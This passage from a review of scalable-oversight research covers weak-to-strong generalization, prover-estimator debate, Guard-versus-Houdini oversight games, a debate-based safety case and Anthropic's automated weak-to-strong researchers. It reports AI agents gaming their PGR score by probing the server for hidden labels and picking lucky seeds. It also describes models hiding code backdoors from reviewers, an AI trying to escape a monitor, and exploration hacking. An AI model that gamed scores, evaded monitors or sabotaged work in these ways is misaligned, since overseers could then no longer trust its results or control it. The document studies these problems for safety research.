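Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of training, a student that starts from random settings learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, because noise overwhelms the signal. Pretraining starts the student near the right answer. Training on weak labels can then bring it closer to that answer than the supervisor is, until the supervisor's consistent errors prevent further progress. But the need for pretraining follows partly from the researchers' deliberate choice of a kind of task that no student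 could learn from scratch with the available data. They acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization occurs without pretraining in other theoretical work, and they limit their claim to language models.

The study doesn't settle the question of leakage. As pretraining continues, a model forms better representations and also trains on more examples of people doing the task, so comparing the saved copies can't separate the two effects. A direct test would remove such examples from the pretraining data and see whether weak labels still worked. If they did, the 2023 results would be better evidence about abilities that no person has ever demonstrated.

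### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

People supervising superhuman models will often have to judge unfamiliar material, but in the main 2023 experiments the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon and colleagues found that students often did worse than their supervisors on corrupted images. They compare a supervisor labeling unfamiliar data to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

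In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied one way in which the data a supervisor labels can differ from the data it was trained on. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on the minority of pictures in which the animal is somewhere unusual. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of such pictures in the supervisor's training data and $\eta_u$ their share in the data it labels for the student. Liu and colleagues proved, for a simplified regression problem, that the student always beats the supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$ grows.

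Suppose 10% of the pictures in the supervisor's training data are unusual. If the student's data has 20%, the squared difference between the two proportions is 0.01, and if it has 50%, the squared difference is 0.16. More varied data could therefore reduce the student's advantage, because the supervisor has to label more of the cases it handles worst. A developer who collected unusual cases for people to label might run into the same problem.

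Both groups propose remedies that need no correct labels for the student's data. Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the items it is most confident about, using a loss designed for noisy labels. This consistently improved results with ten pairs of models, although Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss in their setting. Jeon and colleagues first train the student on items where several supervisors agree, then let it learn how much weight to give each supervisor. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one. The method also helped when supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness instead.

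These remedies may work less well with people. Jeon and colleagues use supervisors trained from different random starting points to represent people with different backgrounds, though they also tried different architectures and training data. People who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer, which the first stage of training would then teach to the student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) describes a related method that asks the supervisor several times and relies more on the labels that seem reliable, but someone who is consistently mistaken will also seem reliable. The paper acknowledges that the method needs further work to suit human labels, which reflect each person's biases and expertise.

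### What oversight researchers took up

Researchers working on debate and other oversight methods have mostly drawn on the main 2023 result and its measure, PGR. Khan and colleagues used a version of PGR, and Elasky and colleagues cited the result as a sign that weak supervision can work. The tests of whether small models resemble people have had less visible influence. The main debate experiments compare judges by how often they are right, but none tests debaters with equally accurate judges who make different kinds of errors. The 2023 stress tests suggest that the kind of error could matter a great deal once a model trains on the judges' verdicts.

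Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to judge the next generation. If they do, it matters less whether the judge resembles a person, but errors similar to those of the model it judges become a more serious concern. A judge and a policy from the same developer may share pretraining data and much of their training, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such a judge would be too lenient.

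Burns and colleagues wrote that their setup removed one important difference between earlier research and the real problem, but they didn't claim it was a perfect analogy, and they made improving it a priority. In an appendix, they recommended listing the remaining differences, testing how much the results depend on each assumption, and revising the setup as researchers learn what future models look like. They also thought the methods should be useful with current models, for instance for aligning GPT-4 with supervision no better than GPT-3's, but they warned against choosing what to study by its immediate usefulness.

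This is a good defense of the original experiments, and later researchers have acted on parts of it. They have varied the data, compared the errors of many models and followed the effect through pretraining. They have done much less work on the supervisors, and apparently no one has tried the proposed test with third-grade pupils. Researchers could run it on questions with known answers, training the strong model on the pupils' labels and, separately, on equally accurate labels from a small model. If the strong model did much worse with the pupils' labels, that would be direct evidence that small models are easier supervisors to learn from than people are.

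## The capability gap in scaling laws, debate theory and safety cases

Burns and colleagues paired students and supervisors of many sizes, over about seven orders of magnitude of compute, and showed how the benefit of weak labels changed as the capability gap widened. Debate researchers rarely varied the gap so thoroughly. DeepMind's 2024 study tested four judges with much the same debater, and Elasky and colleagues compared five pairings. So few pairings can show that debate helps one judge and not another, but not how quickly it stops helping as the gap between judge and debater widens.

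Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, came closer to the 2023 design. They had up to 14 models, from a small Llama 3.2 model to GPT-4o, play four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. Every model played both roles against every other model.

### Rating the overseer and the opponent

Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard ($E_G$) and one as Houdini ($E_H$), fitted to the results so that the Guard's chance of winning is

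$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and wins one game in eleven when rated 400 points below its opponent. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it could play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once it played perfectly. Results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern. They then estimated how steeply each role's rating rises with general ability in the four oversight games.

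| Game | Guard | Houdini | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers who discuss and vote | One secret killer among them | Helps both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge choosing between two answers | The two debaters | Helps only the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Reviewer of a program | Programmer who hides a flaw in it | Helps both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
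| Wargames | Monitor at a fictional AI company | AI that tries to escape | Helps mainly the Guard | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The debaters' steady rating is more encouraging. Since they argue against each other, extra skill on one side offsets extra skill on the other. Khan and colleagues had even found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, too few to detect a small effect of that kind, and on one dataset the judges hardly improved either.

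The success rates in the table are extrapolations. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed they don't level off.

This assumption is doubtful for Backdoor Code. A Houdini wins if its altered program passes the ordinary tests, misbehaves on one chosen input, and escapes the notice of the Guard reviewing it. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. If 60% of working backdoors escaped notice, a Houdini whose backdoors always worked would win 60% of games, and could win more only by making them harder to spot. In the actual games, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than 50% against the weakest Guards, far below the 90% that the extrapolation implies.

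A weakness of Wargames is that Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the results depend partly on that model's judgments of what was plausible.

### Oversight in successive steps

A Guard that can't oversee a much stronger model directly might oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and the success rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game. Let $\Delta_g$ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and $\Delta_d$ the gap between their ratings in the game. If one point of general ability adds one point to either role's rating, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

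$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta_d-\Delta_g+\Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that $\Delta_g=1000$ and $\Delta_d=400$. Oversight succeeds 9% of the time in one step, 41% in two steps, and 62% in five. Beyond six steps, the chance of success falls because each step is another opportunity to fail. Dividing the gap helps here because the game favors the Guard, which would beat a Houdini of equal general ability 97% of the time. In a game that favors the Houdini, a single step is best.

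This resembles the bootstrapping that Burns and colleagues tried in chess, except that one lost oversight game in the nested model makes the whole chain fail. In chess, a student that recovered only part of the gap could still usefully label puzzles for the next student. The nested model also assumes that a Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard once someone has overseen it successfully. But catching a backdoor doesn't change the AI that wrote it. Making that AI trustworthy would take some kind of training, which the games don't include.

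Engels and colleagues cite the 2023 paper twice. In their introduction, they list it among methods by which weaker systems might oversee stronger ones. In an appendix, they distinguish it from their own protocols, which need no training, and suggest that someone could rate "fine-tuning with weak labels" as another game. That would require deciding what counts as a win. If the Guard won whenever the student answered correctly, the stronger party's ability would, oddly, count in the Guard's favor on the 2023 language tasks, because larger students made better use of weak labels. In the four games, that ability counts against the Guard or makes little difference, because the researchers told the Houdini to resist.

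OpenAI's 2023 experiments are context for this study. Engels and colleagues took their debate setup from DeepMind's 2024 work and their backdoor game from research on containing untrustworthy models. They also relate the project to scaling laws for language models, which predict performance from model size, data and compute. Researchers with that background would have had reason to test many pairs of models even without OpenAI's example.

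### Guarantees from the rules of the game

The capability gap between judge and debaters hardly appears in debate theory, because theorists look for rules that make honesty the winning strategy however capable the debaters are. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters run into what Beth Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one.

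Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to challenge, and loses.

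In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the second debater's task. The prover, Alice, still splits the question into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues until it reaches a claim small enough for a person to judge.

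The rounds count down from $d$ to 0, and Alice's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(z_k-\hat p_k),$$

where $\hat p_k$ is Bob's probability for the current claim and $a_k$ is 1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, $z_k$ is the human verdict. Before that, it is the answer implied by a random draw from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so Alice profits from any inconsistency between his estimates. Bob receives the opposite of Alice's reward. The number $\rho$ makes later rounds count for more when it is above 1.

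Bob can now survive the question about the prime. With ten ranges, he gives each a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't tell which range is the exception, so she will probably pick one without a factor, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. She earns almost nothing because, like Bob, she can't find the flaw.

The protocol disadvantages honest provers whose arguments are delicate. If Bob is slightly unsure of every subclaim, an argument that needs all of them may look weak even when it is sound. The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, critics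 would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies, so $\rho=4$. For an argument in which each of $q$ steps must hold, $\rho=q$. A prover with an unstable argument loses even if the argument is correct, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

The second requirement, provability, is that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The main result applies when both requirements hold, and it concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If training comes within $\alpha$ of that equilibrium, with $\alpha<\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, Alice answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance that sets the guarantee. The definition of stability in the first version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, and a corrected version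 of July 2026 fixes it.

The theorem assumes nearly exact training. With $\rho=4$, three levels of subclaims below the question ($d=3$) and $\epsilon=0.01$, Alice is right more than 95% of the time if training comes within $0.01/4^4\approx0.00004$ of equilibrium, on payoffs between −1 and 1. Stability and provability must also each fail on no more than about 4 questions in 100,000. Less exact training might also work, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Bob's computation also grows with a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

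Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked. This would be an advantage over PGR, which can't be calculated without correct answers. However, the payoff is informative only if Bob has learned to play well, since a dishonest Alice can also get a high payoff if Bob estimates poorly.

The theorem places no limit on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. It assumes instead that the human judge is right about the small claim at the end. Judges in the experiments had the harder job of weighing a whole transcript. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped where judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The theorem's guarantee covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as those in training, so it does not establish how a debater generalizes to other questions. The paper's discussion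 of related work covers earlier debate protocols, interactive proofs and the debate experiments of 2023 and 2024, but no weak-to-strong study.

Experiments have barely tested the theory. In an online comment, Irving says that oversight experiments since Barnes's have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Most used short debates, often with a text that debaters could quote, so debaters had little opportunity to hide a flaw in a long chain of subclaims.

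### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection, returns a research paper after perhaps 12 hours, and then the developers reset the data center. The argument makes four claims:

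- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
- A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for the game, so their argument also requires stability, and they list several other gaps. The first claim has only weak support. Algorithms can find the equilibrium quickly in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far larger. The agent might also use "exploration hacking", deliberately never trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. They want evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't yet know how to get it. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob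 further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.

The safety case avoids relying on generalization to unfamiliar situations. Debates continue to evaluate the agent's answers and actions after deployment, and developers regularly retrain it under the same rewards. This is close to the opposite of Leike's "leap of faith", in which developers trust a model on tasks they can't evaluate. The safety case's approach works only if mistakes do little enough harm to be corrected afterward. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.5%, and sabotage requires 100 bad actions. If its errors were spread evenly, the agent would make about ten per run, far too few for sabotage. But it could also average 0.5% by behaving perfectly in 199 runs and badly throughout the next, so retraining would have to respond within a run.

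In this scheme, a model that simulates human judges decides who won each debate. Buhl and colleagues want the model to make few systematic errors in imitating people, and the people to make few systematic errors in judging what is true. Weak-to-strong training, by contrast, fails if the strong model exactly reproduces its supervisor's judgments. Leike's proposal to train a strong model on human debate verdicts would fit into the safety case at this step, replacing the requirement that people make few systematic errors with a hope that the model overcomes them. Buhl and colleagues don't consider this option, and neither their text nor their references mention weak-to-strong work.

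The omission matters because they also assume, without giving evidence, that judges' random errors "should wash out over the course of training", leaving only systematic ones. The 2023 tests with random and consistent label errors support this assumption for finetuning on fixed labels. These tests didn't cover reinforcement learning, but they are some of the most direct evidence available.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and a test in a similar setting supports this. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) asked language models to tell genuine AI research code from versions with subtle sabotage. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge. Splitting the search among many agents, each investigating one possible kind of sabotage, did somewhat better, but the difference was within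 the noise. The project is unfinished, and it tested debate as developers could use it now, whereas the safety case depends on debaters trained to equilibrium.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases depart from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to write one to justify a finished system. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, since its authors wrote it before any such agent existed and used it to decide what to research.

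### Putting learning at the center

Debate theory and the safety case both depend on training to find the winning strategy, but neither shows that it will. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) distinguish checking that a model computes the right answers from teaching it to do so, and argue that the theory has mostly addressed checking. They also doubt that superior computing power will be an AI's main advantage over people, because an AI that seems to solve impossibly hard problems has probably learned something about the cases that occur in the world. For both reasons, they conclude that "learning should be at the centre of any investigation into scalable oversight".

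In their model, a human judge is a verifier $v$, a function that reads a question $x$ and a debate and returns a yes-or-no label. With one argument $p$ from the Proposer and one reply $r$ from the Responder, the true label is the unique $y$ for which

$$\exists p\;\forall r\quad v(x,p,r)=y.$$

Some argument for the true label therefore survives every reply. In earlier theory, the debaters know $v$ and could use it to work out every answer. Lechner and colleagues assume the debaters know only a class $\mathcal V$ of possible judges that includes the real one. In each round, a question arrives, the Proposer suggests a label, the two sides debate it, and the judge gives a verdict. A mistake is a suggested label that differs from the true one, and the measure of success is the total number of mistakes.

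The debaters never see the true label. If the judge rejects a suggested label, it may be wrong, or the Proposer may have argued badly for a correct one. A weak-to-strong student has a simpler task in this respect, since each label it trains on is a direct guess at the answer.

The first result challenges the adversarial design. In some cases, debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments whose verdicts reveal which judge they face, but a Responder who only wants to win has no reason to. Lechner and colleagues use a tree of all possible debates and verdicts to define a "debate learning dimension" for cooperating debaters. It gives the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic strategy can guarantee when every verdict is sound.

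The cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, but developers can't assume that the models they want to oversee share it, so this doesn't show that developers should replace opponents with partners. DeepMind's 2026 training experiments also give practical evidence for using opponents, since an adversarial critic kept the policy from fooling its judge.

The second result covers judges who make mistakes. For any constant $d>1$, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is correct, but $k$ corrupted verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. With $d=20$, verdicts that are wrong 1% of the time could lead to wrong answers in roughly 20% of rounds, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the error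 rate can fall to the rate of bad labels.

This is compatible with the 2023 experiments, in which students made fewer errors than their supervisors, because the theorem describes the worst case, with problems and corrupted verdicts chosen to do the most damage. The 2023 students also benefited from pretraining. In the theory, the class $\mathcal V$ plays the role of pretraining. It contains what the debaters know in advance, and the narrower it is, the less they have to learn from the judge.

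Lechner and colleagues name two papers on repeated games as the closest to their own and discuss no weak-to-strong studies in their related work. They approached the question of how a strong learner responds to a fallible judge through complexity theory. A version of their model with random errors instead of worst-case ones would be easier to compare with OpenAI's results.

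## Weak-to-strong supervision in laboratory plans and automated research

No theory yet predicts how well a frontier model will generalize from flawed supervision, so AI companies have had to decide without one how far to rely on such generalization. OpenAI was the first to fund research on the question. When Burns and colleagues announced their results on December 14, 2023, they also released code for similar experiments and launched a $10 million grant program.

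### OpenAI's grants and the end of its team

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a program, run with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. Weak-to-strong generalization came first on the list of topics, followed by interpretability and scalable oversight. In OpenAI's plan of July 2023, generalization had been one item among several. Five months later the company was paying outsiders to study it, which suggests that the experiments had raised its priority.

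The research that the grants funded is hard to trace. OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public, but the grant announcement came before any awards and names no recipients. One grant helped fund work by Sun and colleagues on easy-to-hard generalization, an alternative to the 2023 design.

The Superalignment team didn't last long enough to follow up its own result. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Quartz reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team and said other research groups would absorb its work. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that by late August Schulman had left too, as had Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Counting Leike, at least four of the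 December announcement's eight authors had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so the research may have continued there in some form.

Much of the agenda moved to Anthropic with Leike, who announced in May 2024 that a new team there would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research". Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that the job sounded almost identical to his old one. Leike and Burns later worked on internal coherence maximization, which does not use weak labels. Kirchner and Leike worked on Anthropic's first study of automated alignment researchers.

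OpenAI still funds outside research on alignment. It has given £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs with other partners. It also set up a fellowship for external researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports. Both programs cover alignment broadly, so they provide little evidence about OpenAI's current interest in weak supervision.

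### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind place it

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* uses "scalable oversight" for the whole problem of overseeing systems smarter than people, and lists several approaches. One is recursive oversight, which starts with an imperfect reward signal, such as the approval of human raters, and uses AI assistants to build a better one. Developers could then repeat the process with better assistants. Debate and amplification fit this description. Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization share a separate entry, for approaches that keep the imperfect signal and hope the model generalizes well from it. Anthropic doesn't rank the two entries.

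The same document explains when relying on generalization should be most difficult. Let $R$ be the overseer's reward and $R^*$ the correct reward, which nobody can observe. If a model can predict the overseer's error, $R-R^*$, then training on $R$ may teach it to exploit that error, as a student might learn which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher marks as right. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about future models imitating human mistakes. Anthropic suggests that easy-to-hard generalization could be especially useful here, and asks for research that combines it with weak-to-strong generalization. It calls its list a "tasting menu" and says it isn't working on everything in it, so the list shows what its researchers find promising but not how the company divides its effort.

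Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states a preference for "amplified oversight", its term for methods that aim to make a person's feedback as good as it would be if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly.

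Weak-to-strong generalization is presented as a way of "sidestepping" the need to improve human oversight. Developers accept a flawed training signal and change something else, such as the objective or the model's architecture, so that the model generalizes as they want. Shah and colleagues object that nobody knows how to design such changes with any guarantee of the result. They plan to work mostly on debate because they have more hope of improving the oversight signal than of controlling generalization well enough to rely on it.

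They base this preference on debate's theoretical properties, but the experiments available in 2025 gave it less support. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that when the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. Weak-to-strong students, by contrast, had beaten their supervisors on most of the language tasks that OpenAI and EleutherAI tried. The comparison isn't entirely fair to DeepMind, which is concerned with whether developers can trust a method on tasks where they can't check the answers. Good average benchmark results don't establish that, as EleutherAI had argued. However, debate's guarantees also depend on an unproven assumption about how well training works.

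DeepMind's plan still relies partly on generalization. Amplified oversight would take too many resources to apply to every action, so less resource-intensive AI judges would do much of the oversight during training and deployment. These judges would typically be weaker than the models they judge. Shah and colleagues would like them to generalize from simple, common cases to complex ones. They don't expect this to work perfectly, so a judge should also recognize when it is uncertain and refer the case to more resource-intensive oversight. The weak supervisors in the 2023 experiments couldn't make such referrals. A developer could test what referrals add by letting a supervisor request a limited number of correct labels for the items it finds hardest.

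### A small field with a loose label

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalog of research directions, estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. That range is too wide to show much more than that the field is small. The entry names Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek, none of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper.

The entry lists four papers: Lang and colleagues' work on debate-aided training, a theoretical paper by Yao and others on the limits of weak-to-strong generalization, Goel and colleagues' study of similar errors, and Engels and colleagues' oversight games, which involved no training. The *Shallow Review* defines the topic as using weaker models to supervise and give feedback to stronger ones. This definition covers all four papers but also much debate research, so the review's count of researchers doesn't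 measure how many people work on the effect OpenAI reported.

### AI agents take on the 2023 problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which uses more of Burns and colleagues' 2023 work than any other laboratory project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem posed in that work and scored them by performance gap recovered (PGR).

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox, and shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the kind of judgment on which OpenAI's student models had done worst.

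The agents raised the PGR from the researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The human baseline was limited because two people had spent a week tuning known methods, while the agents had many more hours and could invent new methods.

The agents did best when each began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic. A fixed workflow also hurt their performance because it led them to start full training runs before testing the assumption behind an idea in a small experiment.

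The problem suits automation because a program can grade every attempt. Agents send their predictions to a server that holds the correct labels, and the server returns a PGR. No person has to evaluate the proposals. Each training run takes less than two hours, so an agent can quickly test an idea and use the score to decide what to try next. The 2023 design made this possible by replacing the human overseer with a small model and keeping the correct answers for scoring. Researchers could automate a debate experiment in the same way if a model judged it, but with human judges the agents would spend much of their time waiting.

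### How the agents gamed the score

The server hid the labels, but agents could infer some of them from the scores it returned. For each of the five test items they were least sure about, agents changed only that answer, submitted again, and learned the correct label from whether the PGR went up. They also trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. On programming problems, agents ran the code against tests, or worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct.

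Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But even honest agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high. Burns and colleagues had faced a milder form of the same risk.

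The tricks also expose a weakness in PGR, which measures the student's accuracy regardless of how the student achieved it. A student that picks the most common answer to a mathematics problem can score well without learning anything from its supervisor. Some of these tricks still worked on test problems from a different source.

### Whether the methods transfer

Tests on other tasks are better evidence than the PGR of 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming, adjusting settings but not the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied heavily on judgments the strong model made before any training, and these were much poorer for code.

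A test on a production model shows this dependence more clearly. Anthropic says the researchers tried the agents' "most effective" method on Claude Sonnet 4, but Wen and colleagues say the method tested had a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, nobody has reported how the method with a PGR of 0.97 performs on a production model.

The method they tried treats each weak label as evidence of uncertain quality and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. In simplified form,

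$$P(y\mid w,x)\propto P(w\mid y,x)\,P_s(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the item, $y$ the correct answer, $w$ the weak label and $P_s$ the strong model's opinion before training. The method estimates $P(w\mid y,x)$, the reliability of the label, from signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model keeps its opinion when the prompt changes. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its predictions then help to revise the estimates, and the cycle runs twice.

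Suppose the weak label favors reply B, but the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. Suppose also that the supervisor picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The probability that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.70,$$

so the strong model overrules its supervisor. If the strong model had no opinion and gave each reply 50%, the result would be about 0.36 and the weak label would stand.

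On Claude Sonnet 4, the method added half a percentage point, which was within the noise, because the base model showed little preference between the two replies. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter answer, without letting it reason first. Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it. OpenAI's confidence loss, which also relied on the student's own predictions, had failed on similar data.

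The study's claims about originality also need some caution. Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas "alien" and give "overlap density" as an example. In the agents' version, a program scores each weak label by how well it fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, and the student trains on the higher-scoring half. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already used the name "overlap density" for a property of data that promotes weak-to-strong generalization. The two may differ in detail, but the agents evidently drew on existing work.

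Anthropic hopes that a method that worked across many fields could train agents to evaluate aspects of research that have no answer key, such as how well a project is scoped. That would be a step toward Leike's plan to automate alignment research. But the agents found their methods by repeatedly checking them against correct answers. Developers would have to trust such a method on tasks where they couldn't check it this way, and the mixed results on programming and on Claude Sonnet 4 give them reason to hesitate.

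### Benchmarked failures instead of scalable oversight

Later in 2026, in Anthropic's next study of this kind, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks already measure, instead of working on weak-to-strong supervision. The ten included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

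Chen and colleagues preferred these failures to hard-to-supervise problems, such as scalable oversight, because benchmarks can measure success and progress is slow mainly for lack of researchers' time. They also consider the work safer to automate, since benchmarks test whether a fix works, whereas people judging an automated researcher's work on a hard-to-supervise problem may miss its mistakes.

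This is compatible with the April study, which Anthropic had presented as work on scalable oversight, because the weak-to-strong experiment has an answer key that the problem it represents lacks. The answer key lets agents make rapid progress on the experiment, but it also makes the experiment an imperfect model of the problem. The safety argument is also weaker than it sounds, since language models grade some of the benchmarks and can miss mistakes too.

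Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

$$\text{closed fraction}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The formula resembles PGR, but it has no weak supervisor, and its upper limit is a perfect score instead of a model trained on correct labels. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them.

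For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as a sign that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

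The improvements carried over better than those in the April study. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the reported methods came from those attempts. All ten trained models got worse at following precise instructions, by as much as 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a decline in all ten is unlikely to be chance.

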